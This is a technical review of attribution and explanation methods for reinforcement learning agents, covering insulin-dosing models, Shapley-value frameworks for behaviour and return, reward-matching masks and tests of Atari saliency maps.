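Each row correctly explains its own formula. Only the first formula is safe for choosing a dose, because the last one predicts that extra insulin will raise glucose.

For an insulin-dosing agent, the attribution sign that a doctor should expect for a past dose depends on how long ago the dose was given. Insulin from an hour ago is still active, which is a reason to give less now. A high dose yesterday may mean that the patient needs a lot of insulin, which is a reason to give more today.

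### SHAP and LIME on insulin-dosing agents

The published attribution work on glucose-controlling agents uses SHAP and LIME. No one appears to have published work applying Grad-CAM, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT to such an agent. Integrated gradients might work better here than in video games. The baseline could be a quiet night with steady glucose and only background insulin. Points between that baseline and a history after a meal would have a smaller insulin dose and a smaller rise in glucose, which is more realistic than the half-bright ball that interpolation produces in Pong.

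Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026), in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, trained a deep Q-network on OhioT1DM, a dataset with eight weeks of records from twelve people with type 1 diabetes. The state covers two hours of glucose readings, meals, exercise and insulin doses. The actions are fixed doses such as 0.5, 1 or 1.5 units, and the reward favours glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Taku and colleagues trained the agent for only ten episodes. They acknowledge that it had not fully converged and plan to use at least 300 episodes in future.

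The paper presents SHAP and LIME as explanations of the recommended doses, but the target output in its results is a predicted glucose level. A deep Q-network outputs a Q-value for each dose, and it is unclear how this one also produces a glucose forecast. To explain why the agent chose 1.5 units over 0.5, one would attribute the difference between the Q-values of those two doses.

| Feature | Range of SHAP scores | LIME scores for one forecast of 148.7 mg/dL |
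|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate in meals | −25 to +10 | +8.27 |
| Exercise duration | −10 to +10 | −0.77 |
| Insulin dose | −10 to +5 | +2.90 |
| Exercise intensity | mostly −7 to 0 | +2.27 |

Taku and colleagues conclude that carbohydrate is the dominant factor raising glucose. But its largest SHAP scores by magnitude are negative, and they occur for the largest meals. One possible reason is that large meals came with large insulin doses, so the network learned their combined effect. This could also explain why insulin raises the forecast in the LIME results, a finding that Taku and colleagues attribute to a delay or mismatch in timing.

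They judged the explanations plausible but did not test them by changing a meal or a dose and checking whether the output changed as the scores predicted. They nevertheless suggest using the scores in treatment. For instance, if carbohydrate is consistently the top factor and little insulin is active, the system could advise injecting 15 to 20 minutes before a meal.

In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP to GLUCOSE, an agent that learned insulin dosing from the records of 5,228 patients. Current and past glucose readings ranked high in importance, as did signs of severe illness such as mechanical ventilation. Desman and colleagues argue that this agreement with clinical intuition suggests the agent uses clinically relevant information.

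Desman and colleagues' comparison of doses is more direct evidence of how the agent behaves. In the test records where it disagreed most with clinicians, glucose averaged 142 mg/dL. The clinicians gave 5.9 units of insulin on average, while the agent recommended 1.8. The team trained 200 models before selecting one. Comparing SHAP rankings across those that performed about equally well would show how much attribution shifts between correlated features.

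### Making explanations agree with doctors

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, found that integrated gradients and SHAP gave rankings at odds with medical knowledge. Their model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They describe it as a deep learning model trained on insulin doses derived from experts and do not call it a reinforcement learning agent. They cite as its source the system in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which combined supervised learning from clinicians' doses with reinforcement learning in a simulated patient. The titration study is therefore only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning agents.

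He and colleagues compared the methods on records of 1,275 patients from one hospital and 292 from two others. Integrated gradients and SHAP both ranked past injections highly, but these injections did not match the insulin regimen the model was predicting. For some regimens, blood glucose ranked as unimportant. SHAP also showed no significant association between age and dose, and integrated gradients showed none between kidney function and dose.

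He and colleagues replaced these methods with the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, which scores pairs of features as well as single ones. If $T$ is the set of features already revealed, the joint effect of features $i$ and $j$ is

$$\delta_{ij}f(T)=f(T\cup\{i,j\})-f(T\cup\{i\})-f(T\cup\{j\})+f(T).$$

This is zero if the effects of the two features are additive. The index takes a weighted average over the possible sets $T$. Pairs of features matter in insulin dosing because a rise in glucose means something different after a reduced dose than after an increased one.

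They then added medical rules to the calculation. Three specialists reviewed the explanations, and the team converted their objections into penalties. A program estimates the scores $\alpha$ by fitting a regression to the model's outputs on altered inputs, so the full objective is

$$\min_\alpha\; L_{\text{fit}}(\alpha)+\sum_k \lambda_k C_k(\alpha),$$

where $C_k$ penalizes scores that break rule $k$ and $\lambda_k$ sets the strength of the penalty. One rule discourages scores that treat a rise in glucose as a reason for less insulin.

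In one case, a patient's insulin dose before lunch had fallen from 6 units to 3, and glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L (about 211 to 267 mg/dL). According to the original index, this combination lowered the next recommended dose. With the medical rules added, the index indicated that the combination raised the dose, although the dosing model had not changed. If the combination really did lower the model's recommended dose, the new explanation hid a dangerous error.

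Experts preferred the constrained explanations. The share of the experts' chosen features that appeared in the top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%, and the share of explanation items with the right feature, direction and size rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. But the penalties encode the same kind of medical knowledge that the experts used to judge the explanations, so these figures would probably have risen even if the explanations had become less faithful.

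He and colleagues also measured permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values among records and checks how much the model's accuracy falls. Past insulin doses remained influential, which supports at least part of the ranking from integrated gradients and SHAP. Earlier doses are useful to a model that learns to reproduce expert doses, because doctors often adjust a dose from the previous one. Doses of different insulin types may also vary together, which could explain why the attribution methods gave credit to injections of the wrong type.

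Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 cases. Their average error was 1.14 units without help, 1.01 with the model's recommended dose, and 0.89 with the dose and its explanation. The last improvement was not statistically significant. Average confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then 8.49 out of 10. In ten cases with randomly generated explanations, the benefit shrank or reversed, especially for junior doctors.

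The random explanations contradicted medical knowledge, so this test compares plausible explanations with implausible ones. A plausible but unfaithful explanation might have raised confidence just as much, even when the recommended dose was wrong.

### An implausible explanation that exposed a fault

Prendin and colleagues show why correcting an implausible explanation can be a mistake. They trained two recurrent networks to forecast the glucose of one person in the OhioT1DM dataset. The networks had similar errors at 30 minutes, 21.4 and 21.7 mg/dL. The slightly less accurate one had a fixed preprocessing layer to help it separate the effects of insulin and carbohydrate. According to SHAP, insulin lowered this network's forecasts but raised the other's.

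They then built each network into a tool that compares forecasts for several correction doses and recommends the dose whose forecast is closest to a target. In simulated replays of five periods after meals, the tool using the network that had implausible scores never recommended a correction, as one would expect if that network predicts that insulin raises glucose. With the other network's 30-minute forecasts, the tool increased the time glucose spent between 70 and 180 mg/dL from 60.9% to 80.7%.

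The test covered only one person and five meals, and the networks forecast glucose rather than acting as reinforcement learning agents. Still, the implausible attribution scores correctly revealed a fault that the forecast errors had not. A rule that forced insulin's score to be negative would have hidden that fault.

As with Fischer and colleagues' hypotheses about job scheduling, a mismatch with medical knowledge does not show whether the network or the attribution method is at fault. A match is no more conclusive, because the method may have produced a medically plausible explanation that misdescribes the network. Medical knowledge can help test the method only after someone has separately checked how the network responds. For example, one could raise a past dose in small steps and record the agent's next recommendation. If the recommendation falls steadily but the method gives an above-baseline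 dose a positive attribution, the method is wrong.

### What other doses would have done

A patient may be less interested in which readings led to a dose than in whether a different dose would have worked better. Dong, Zhang and Feng, in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, address this by looking for an alternative sequence of doses that earns more reward with as little change as possible. For original doses $a_t$ and alternatives $a'_t$, they measure the change as

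$$D=\sum_t\frac{|a_t-a'_t|}{|a_t|+\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is a positive constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling a small dose costs about as much as doubling a large one. If $\delta$ is small, adding insulin where the agent gave none is expensive.

Dong and colleagues find the alternatives by training a new policy to maximize total reward minus a multiple of $D$. The policy runs in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, starting from the same state as the original sequence. A user can also fix the doses in certain states, such as 0.03 units whenever glucose is below 100 mg/dL. In one example with this rule, the alternative doses raised the total reward for an hour from 12.8 to 13.7.

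For a single simulated patient, the method without fixed doses found a better sequence for 53% of the test segments, while rerunning the original policy did so for 44%. With three patients, the figures were 44% and 39%. Each test set had only 18 segments, and the success of the reruns suggests that chance accounts for some of the apparent gains.

These sequences show what would have happened in the simulator, which attribution scores cannot do, but they do not attribute the agent's original doses to its inputs or show why it chose them. Each segment also lasts only an hour, which is less time than rapid-acting insulin takes to peak. An alternative with more insulin could therefore earn a higher reward within the hour and cause dangerously low glucose afterwards. The new policy is poorly equipped to prevent this because its state includes the current glucose level, its rate of change and carbohydrate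 intake, but not past doses.

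## Explaining behaviour and return over many steps

An insulin dose acts for hours, but an attribution for that dose explains only the number the network computed when choosing it. The same limitation applies to other sequential tasks. In Pong, whether the highlighted pixels helped the agent win the point depends on where the ball goes and what the agent does next.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) showed in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that attribution scores for the critic's value estimate explain its forecast of future reward, but not how a feature affects the agent's behaviour. To find a feature's contribution, one hides the feature and records how the estimate changes. But the estimate is still for an agent that sees every feature when it acts. An agent that really lacked the feature might act differently and earn a different return.

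### Hiding features from the agent or from the forecast

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, address this objection with separate explanations of behaviour, outcomes and predictions. All three use Shapley values but differ in the characteristic function, which determines the number obtained when only a subset $C$ of the features is known.

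For behaviour, the number is the probability of an action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C)=\mathbb E\big[\pi(a\mid S)\,\big|\,S_C=s_C\big].$$

The average covers only the states that the agent visits under its own policy and that match $s$ on the known features. For continuous actions, the mean action replaces the probability. Averaging the numbers of discrete actions would be meaningless, because action 2 is not halfway between actions 1 and 3.

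For an outcome, the number is the return that the agent would actually collect:

$$\tilde v_s(C)=\mathbb E_{\mu}\big[G_t\mid S_t=s\big].$$

The policy $\mu$ uses $\tilde\pi_s(C)$ to choose actions in state $s$ and the original policy in every other state. The environment still responds to the full state, so only the agent loses information.

For a prediction, the number is an average of value estimates $\hat v$:

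$$\hat v_s(C)=\mathbb E\big[\hat v(S)\,\big|\,S_C=s_C\big].$$

Here the forecaster loses information and the agent's play stays the same.

If a state has only two features, $x$ and $y$, the Shapley value of $x$ averages its effect when it comes first and when it comes second:

$$\phi_x=\tfrac12\big[v(\{x\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{x,y\})-v(\{y\})\big].$$

### A bonus that the agent cannot influence

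Suppose $x$ and $y$ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent has two actions. It receives a reward of 1 if its action matches $x$, plus $5y$ whatever it does. The trained agent always reads $x$ correctly and ignores $y$, so its return is $1+5y$. The table shows the three characteristic functions in a state where $y=1$.

| Features known | Behaviour: probability of the correct action | Outcome: actual return | Prediction: estimated return |
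|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| $x$ only | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| $y$ only | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Both | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| **Score of $x$** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Score of $y$** | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

Attribution to the value function gives all the credit to $y$, which is right for a forecast, since only $y$ makes one state worth more than another. But it would mislead someone who wants to know which input the agent needs. A camera failure that hid $y$ would not change the agent's return, while one that hid $x$ would lower it by 0.5 on average.

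Behaviour and outcome scores happen to match here because a correct action is worth 1. If it were worth 20, the outcome score of $x$ would rise to 10, but its behaviour score would stay at 0.5.

The outcome function hides features in only one state, which can make information that persists across states look unimportant. Suppose a warning light stays on for ten frames and the agent needs to see it once. Hiding it in any single frame does no harm, because the agent sees it in the next one. The 2023 paper by Beechey and colleagues also defines a global version, which hides the features in every state. That version would show that the light matters, but not when the agent needed it.

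Averaging scores over an episode can also hide a feature's influence, because positive and negative scores cancel. In the example, $x$ raises the probability of action 1 by 0.5 in half of all states and lowers it by 0.5 in the others, so its average behaviour score is zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that, for every feature and every policy, signed behaviour and prediction scores average to zero over the states the agent visits. Outcome scores need not cancel, and the outcome score of $x$ is 0.5 in every state.

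### Road signs, gridworlds and a taxi

The 2025 paper illustrates the framework with a vehicle that passes two road signs. The first sign points right and gives the distance to the goal as 10 miles, but turning left would reach it just as fast. The second points left and gives the distance as 2 miles, and a wrong turn there takes the vehicle off the map. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 10. Direction and distance receive equal scores in this example, so the table gives one number for both.

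| Target | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome: actual return | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction: estimated return | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The sign at the first junction determines which way the vehicle turns but has no effect on the return. It still lowers the predicted return because it shows that the vehicle has two moves left.

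The equal scores can also be misleading. Distance gets half the credit even if the vehicle never uses it, because on this route it identifies the junction as well as direction does. KernelSHAP fills in the hidden feature independently of the visible one, so it would correctly give distance a score of zero for such a vehicle. But this would require testing the vehicle on a sign that points left and gives 10 miles, which it never encounters. Beechey and colleagues avoid this approach because a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret.

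Two examples in the 2023 paper show that prediction scores can give weight to information the agent doesn't need and miss information it does. In a small gridworld where the best move is always north, the value function gives the agent's vertical position a score of −0.5 in a starting square, although the agent would do equally well without that information. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, every game ends in a draw, so the value is always zero, as are all prediction scores. The outcome scores highlight the opponent's two squares in a row, which the agent must block to avoid losing.

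Information can also have a negative outcome score. In a taxi game, the agent has to pick up a passenger before driving to the destination. If it knows the destination but not where the passenger is, it is more likely to drive to the destination too early, which lowers its return. In another gridworld, one coordinate raised the probability of the best action more than the other did, but it also raised the probability of the worst action, so both contributed equally to the return.

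Even exact scores can be explained wrongly. The 2023 paper plausibly explains that the taxi's $y$ coordinate mattered more than its $x$ coordinate because seeing $y$ prevents pick-ups in the wrong place. The 2025 paper reports that the two coordinates had been accidentally swapped, and that the explanation had considered only some of the feature combinations that enter a Shapley value.

Beechey and colleagues followed a better practice in their Minesweeper example, where squares hiding mines had negative outcome scores. They guessed that seeing a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it, then checked the behaviour scores, which were positive for opening those squares.

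### The cost of Shapley values for return

An exact score requires averaging over states for each subset of features, so the computation grows with $2^n$ times the number of states, where $n$ is the number of features. Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 grid, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, is close to the limit for exact calculation. Explaining outcomes takes more computation than explaining the other two, because each subset defines a new policy, and measuring its return requires running the agent or learning another value function.

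Beechey and Şimşek's FastSVERL replaces the sums with trained networks. For behaviour, one network receives a state in which a special value marks the hidden features. It is trained to predict the agent's action probabilities with the smallest squared error, and the prediction that minimises this error given only the known features is the average that defines $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$. A second network is trained to output all the Shapley values for a state at once. For outcomes, a value network takes the state to be explained and the set of known features as extra inputs, so one network covers all the altered policies.

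The team checked these networks on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind small enough for exact calculation, with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for behaviour averages, outcome averages and outcome scores. The typical error could still be as large as 0.1, which would matter for scores as small as those in the road-sign example.

In a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, exact calculation would involve about $2\times10^{22}$ terms. The two behaviour networks stopped improving after about 1.9 million training updates in total, nearly the same as for 24 features. Training therefore remains feasible, but a network can stop improving without being accurate, and there are no exact scores to check it against. In a separate gridworld test, the number of updates needed to reach a fixed error target grew with the number of states.

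Beechey and Şimşek also found that replacing the first network with one randomly drawn matching state halved the training time and improved accuracy. For an agent that is still learning, explanations kept up with the policy if the explanation networks were updated at least 10 times for each agent update. With only one or two updates, the explanations' error rose sharply when the agent improved quickly. States with continuous values remain difficult because stored experience covers them too sparsely to estimate the averages.

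### Reconstructing actions from attributions

An approach that takes less computation is to keep ordinary single-step scores and test whether they predict what the agent does. In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) object that a heatmap for one action leaves the viewer to guess why the agent rejected the others, and they use a vote in place of that guess.

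1. For every feature $i$, such as a food pellet in Pac-Man, compute an attribution score $g_i(a)$ for each action $a$.
2. Assign the feature to the action it supports most, $G_i=\arg\max_a g_i(a)$.
3. Count the votes of all features within a distance $\lambda$ of the agent. The action with the most votes is the reconstructed action $\hat f(s)$.

A second version includes all features and weights each vote by $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance. Agreement is the share of states in which the vote matches the agent's choice:

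$$L=\mathbb E_s\Big[\mathbf 1\big\{\hat f(s)=\arg\max_a Q(s,a)\big\}\Big].$$

The table shows agreement at the distance that worked best for each method. Occlusion replaces a feature with a blank value, and the smoothed gradient averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. For both Pac-Man games, only food pellets had a vote.

| Game | Occlusion | SARFA | Plain gradient | Smoothed gradient | Integrated gradients |
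|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, grid of object locations | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, images | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders, images | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Breakout, images | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that perturbation methods are much better suited to reconstructing actions. The first row supports this conclusion, because the gradient methods do little better than random guessing, which would be right a quarter of the time in a version of Pac-Man with four moves. Perturbing the input by removing one pellet also gives a position that could occur in the game, whereas integrated gradients used an empty grid as its baseline. On images, however, the advantage of perturbation methods is small, and the plain gradient does best in Space Invaders.

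Even the best score for an image game is below 50%, partly because the vote ignores how strongly each feature supports an action. Suppose three pellets and an approaching ghost are all to the west. Each pellet counts as one vote for "west" and the ghost as one vote for "east", so the reconstructed agent runs into the ghost, even though all four attributions may be correct. High agreement would also be inconclusive, since a rule that always names the agent's most common move can score above chance.

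The distance $\lambda$ relies on human knowledge of the game. In Breakout, for example, it is the number of bricks between the agent and the target brick. Altering features far from Pac-Man rarely changed its move, which supports using a cutoff in that game. But the value of $\lambda$ at which votes best match the next action does not measure how far ahead the agent plans, although the paper treats it as if it did.

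Chen and colleagues also applied the method to four Pac-Man agents with success rates of 0%, 8%, 49% and 90%. Votes based on ghosts matched the weakest agent's moves about as well as the better agents' moves, so the researchers concluded that the agent learned to survive before it learned to win. Votes based on scared ghosts, which Pac-Man can eat for points, matched the moves better as the success rate rose.

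Occlusion takes fairly little compute. It needs one extra forward pass for each feature, and each pass returns the scores of all the actions, so occluding 50 pellets one at a time takes 51 passes per state. Gradient methods need a backward pass for every action.

### Turning SHAP scores into a simpler policy

SILVER (2025) and ReShap (2026) turn SHAP scores into a simpler policy that people can inspect as a whole, so they don't have to read thousands of separate explanations of individual actions. SILVER fits a regression to states near the boundary between two actions.

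The paddle agent from the section on integrated gradients shows why SHAP scores can help find that boundary. Its preference for moving right is $2(b-p)$, where $b$ is the ball's position and $p$ is the paddle's. If both positions average 0.5, the SHAP scores are $2(b-0.5)$ for the ball and $-2(p-0.5)$ for the paddle. They add up to zero wherever $b=p$. A line fitted to those states gives the rule "move right if the ball is to the right of the paddle", which reproduces the agent exactly.

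A simpler policy fitted to imitate the agent can play the game by itself, so researchers can measure its return over whole episodes. This is a stricter test than agreement on recorded states. A policy that picks the same action as the agent 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of matching it through 100 steps, assuming errors are independent. After its first error, the simpler policy may reach states that the agent never visited and that were not in the data used to fit it.

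Agents can behave differently and still get the same return. For example, a vehicle that always turned left at the first road sign would get the same return as one that followed the sign. Researchers therefore need to compare both actions and returns.

Computing the scores takes much more computation than fitting the simple policy afterwards. With 10 features there are 1,024 subsets, so exact scores for 1,000 states against 100 background states take about 100 million queries. Sampling reduces this number but adds noise near the boundary, where small errors change the action.

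### Why gradients stop at the environment

Backpropagation would be a cheaper way to trace return to the input, if it could reach the reward. For a continuous action $a$ and an input pixel $x_i$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\partial r}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}.$$

Using gradients to trace a reward back to the agent's input through its action requires two derivatives. The policy network provides the derivative of the action with respect to the input. The derivative of the reward with respect to the action depends on the environment, but a real road or a game emulator produces a reward and a new state without their derivatives. Over several steps, the calculation also needs the derivative of each new state with respect to the previous state and action.

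With discrete actions, the chain of derivatives breaks earlier, at the choice of action, because a slight change to a pixel usually leaves the action the same, so the derivative is zero. With continuous actions, a simulator with known, smooth equations could pass gradients back, but most agents train without one.

### Matching rewards instead of actions

*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains the explanation with reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass from actions to rewards. The paper criticises methods that look for a small part of the image from which the agent would choose the same action. A car that avoids a collision by steering 0.12 to the left earns the same reward as one that steers 0.15, so an explanation that must reproduce 0.12 exactly may highlight details that make no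 difference to success.

Their method trains a network that outputs a mask $m$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The fixed agent chooses $a=\pi(s)$ from the full image and $\tilde a=\pi(s\odot m)$ from the masked one. The mask network then receives the reward

$$\tilde r=-\big(R(s,a)-R(s,\tilde a)\big)^2,$$

which is highest when both actions earn the same. A penalty on the sum of the mask values discourages it from keeping the whole image. PPO improves the mask by trying it and observing $\tilde r$, so nobody needs the derivative of $R$.

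Matching the reward of a single step works only if rewards arrive often. When a torpedo takes 15 frames to hit its target, firing and waiting both earn zero at first, so an empty mask would match the reward and avoid the penalty. A longer version compares discounted rewards over $K$ steps. The agent chooses only its first action from the masked image, then sees full images again. This is close to the outcome function of Beechey and colleagues, which also removes information in one state and then lets the agent carry on as usual. With $K=10$, the comparison would still end before the torpedo hits.

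To judge the masks, Yang and colleagues let Atari agents play with masked images only. The table gives average returns over five random seeds.

| Game | Reward matching | Action matching | Perturbation map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

Reward matching has at most a small advantage over action matching. Both do much better than perturbation and gradient maps, but they were trained to find masks with which the agent could still play. Perturbation and gradient maps only rank pixels, and using them as masks produces images unlike those the agent trained on.

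The experiments with a simulated car are more informative. Reward matching highlighted the white line on the right of the lane and, when no other line was visible, the one on the left. Action matching highlighted both white lines and the yellow line in the middle. Yang and colleagues then removed each line in turn and tested the car's driving with 100 random seeds. Performance fell sharply without the right line, fell slightly without the left line, and hardly changed without the yellow one.

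They also used reinforcement learning to train a mask that matched actions instead of rewards. The yellow line reappeared, so the difference came from the matching target, not the training method.

In Yang and colleagues' measurements, masked images reproduced the car's actions less closely without the yellow line and more closely with two more yellow lines added. They call the highlight on the yellow line redundant, but the line seems to affect the exact speed or steering angle without affecting the reward. In the 2025 framework's terms, action matching explains behaviour and reward matching explains an outcome, so both maps may be right.

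They found the same highlight after retraining the car on a road without the yellow line, and argued that the car's decisions could not depend on a feature absent from its training. This argument is less convincing, because a network can respond to an unfamiliar line, and the map may have correctly shown such a response.

Reward matching requires a new round of reinforcement learning for every agent. It also needs a simulator that can start twice from the same state, because each sample compares two futures. With $K=10$, each sample takes up to 20 simulated steps.

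### Integrating expected reward

Integrated policy gradient, a method from 2026, uses the same path integral as integrated gradients, but attributes expected reward to a language model's internal activations. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The reward may depend on the finished answer, for example on whether a mathematical result is correct.

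To derive such a score, we give each internal component $i$ a multiplier $m_i$, which is 1 when the component works normally and 0 when it is off. Let $\tau$ be a complete sequence of states and actions, $R(\tau)$ its total reward, and $J(m)$ the expected total reward with multipliers $m$.

**Step 1.** Write the expected reward as a sum over all possible sequences:

$$J(m)=\sum_\tau P_m(\tau)R(\tau),\qquad P_m(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_m(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

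**Step 2.** Differentiate with respect to $m_i$. Since $\partial P=P\,\partial\log P$, the result is again an average over sequences:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial m_i}=\mathbb E_\tau\left[R(\tau)\,\frac{\partial\log P_m(\tau)}{\partial m_i}\right].$$

**Step 3.** The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's probabilities $p$ do not depend on the multipliers, so they drop out:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial m_i}=\mathbb E_\tau\left[R(\tau)\sum_t\frac{\partial\log\pi_m(a_t\mid s_t)}{\partial m_i}\right].$$

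This is the policy gradient that reinforcement learning uses for training, but taken with respect to a multiplier instead of a weight. Computing it requires only sampled rewards and derivatives of the policy network.

**Step 4.** Raise all multipliers together from 0 to 1 and integrate:

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial J}{\partial m_i}\bigg|_{m=(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)}d\alpha,\qquad \sum_i\phi_i=J(1,\dots,1)-J(0,\dots,0).$$

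The second equation is completeness for expected reward.

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability $\sigma(3m_1+m_2-2)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and a right answer earns 1. The probability is 0.12 with both components off and 0.88 with both on, a difference of 0.76. A small change in $m_1$ always has three times the effect of the same change in $m_2$, so the first component gets 0.57 of the difference and the second gets 0.19.

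Baselines are still a problem, because a language model with half-strength activations may write nonsense, which gets no reward. A component that only keeps the grammar intact could then receive a large score for solving mathematics. Averaging over sampled answers also adds noise, because the reward for the whole answer multiplies the gradients of all its tokens, including tokens that had no effect on the reward. With 20 points on the path and 100 sampled answers at each, one explanation requires 2,000 generated answers and as many backward passes.

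### Which step mattered

The first step in explaining a long episode may be to find when the decisive action occurred. EDGE (2021) fits a model that predicts an episode's final reward from its sequence of states and actions, and derives an importance score for each time step. It can use recorded episodes, so it doesn't need to pass gradients through the environment. However, the recordings must include different outcomes, because if the agent wins every time, the final reward never varies and the model can't learn which steps affect it.

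A step can also predict the result without causing it. Suppose an agent picks up a key at step 10 and uses it to open a door at step 80. Standing at the door with the key predicts success almost perfectly, but the choice that mattered was picking up the key, and by step 80 the agent may have only one sensible action left.

One can measure a step's importance by returning to that step, trying other actions and letting the agent continue. The importance is the return after the original action minus the average return after the alternatives. For a 200-step episode with 20 reruns per step and an average of 100 steps left to play, this takes 400,000 simulated steps. A Q-network can estimate the same difference without reruns, but any errors in the network affect the estimate.

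### Past observations in recurrent memory

When an agent has recurrent memory, the evidence for its action may no longer be on the screen. Suppose it sees a green light at the start of a corridor and turns left 20 steps later because of it. A heatmap of the frame at the turn can't highlight the light. Hiding the light at that point wouldn't reveal its effect either, because it is already stored in the agent's memory.

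Some tools examine the memory itself. DRLViz, as Yang and colleagues describe it, reorders the memory's units so that viewers can pick out decisive groups. To reach the light, however, an explanation has to go back through the earlier steps. If the memory $h_t$ depends on $h_{t-1}$ and the observation $o_t$, the gradient of output $y_t$ with respect to an observation $k$ steps earlier is

$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial o_{t-k}}=\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial h_t}\left(\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\partial h_{t-j}}{\partial h_{t-j-1}}\right)\frac{\partial h_{t-k}}{\partial o_{t-k}}.$$

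If the memory keeps 90% of its content at each step, the product of the per-step derivatives after 20 steps is $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$, which correctly reflects how much the memory has faded. But a memory unit can also store a green light by saturating at its highest value, where small changes in the light have almost no effect. The gradient is then close to zero, even though a red light would have reversed the turn. Integrated gradients avoids this problem if its baseline is the same sequence with a red light.

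The backward pass covers every step since the observation, so the program has to store the network's activations for all of them. A perturbation method changes the light and reruns the network from that frame onward, which takes 21 forward passes for this one feature.

Both calculations keep the later frames as recorded. In a real episode, a red light might have made the agent stop at once and never see those frames. The scores therefore explain how the network processed one recorded history. Measuring the light's effect on the return requires changing the light in the simulator and letting the agent continue from there.

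## Tests of whether the highlighted features drive the agent's actions

If a heatmap correctly shows that an agent moved its paddle because of the ball, moving the ball should change what the agent does. Researchers who publish heatmaps of agents rarely check such predictions. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen searched 90 papers and found, in 11 of them, 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, the researchers treated the bright regions as the agent's focus, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. They gave further evidence for only three of the claims. For one, it was only more maps from further runs of the game. For the other two, they altered the picture, for example by adding an object to find out whether the agent had memorised the scene.

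No experiment could have settled some of these claims. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would distinguish this from the agent shooting at everything in range. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are highlighted, what the agent has learned about them and what behaviour results, so that an experiment can contradict the claim.

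### Editing the game

A game draws each frame from a hidden state, such as the positions of all the objects. Blurring part of a frame changes the picture but not the state, so the agent receives a picture the game would never draw. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state and let the game redraw the screen. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every brick or enemy. The most useful edits preserve the concept under test. For instance, mirroring a wall with a tunnel in it preserves the tunnel. Moving the player is less useful because it changes too many things at once.

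"Exploratory Not Explanatory" (Atrey et al., 2020) trained A2C agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game in which the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. It then used gradient maps, blur maps and maps based on removing objects to test three hypotheses that saliency maps had suggested.

In Breakout, the maps were bright at the tunnel through the brick wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. To test this, the team moved the wall sideways. If the agent was aiming at tunnels, the bright region should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as bright. Instead, it faded when the wall moved left and grew brighter when the wall moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern.

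This counts against the general claim about tunnels, but the maps may still be correct. An agent that always digs in the same place has no need to recognise a tunnel anywhere else, so a correct map of that agent would highlight the tunnel less when it moved. The team measured how brightly the maps highlighted the tunnel, not where the agent sent the ball. Huber and colleagues similarly object that a hypothesis may fail because the map is faulty or because a person misread a correct map.

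In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. One explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to its route, since the game is deterministic and the score shows roughly how far it has progressed. The team altered the score in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it for the whole game
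- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

The agent earned less reward under all four edits, by differing amounts, usually because it died early. But the brightness of the score followed nearly the same course as in normal play. Across the edits, the change in brightness correlated only weakly with the change in reward (0.04 to 0.27), and all but one of these correlations were statistically insignificant.

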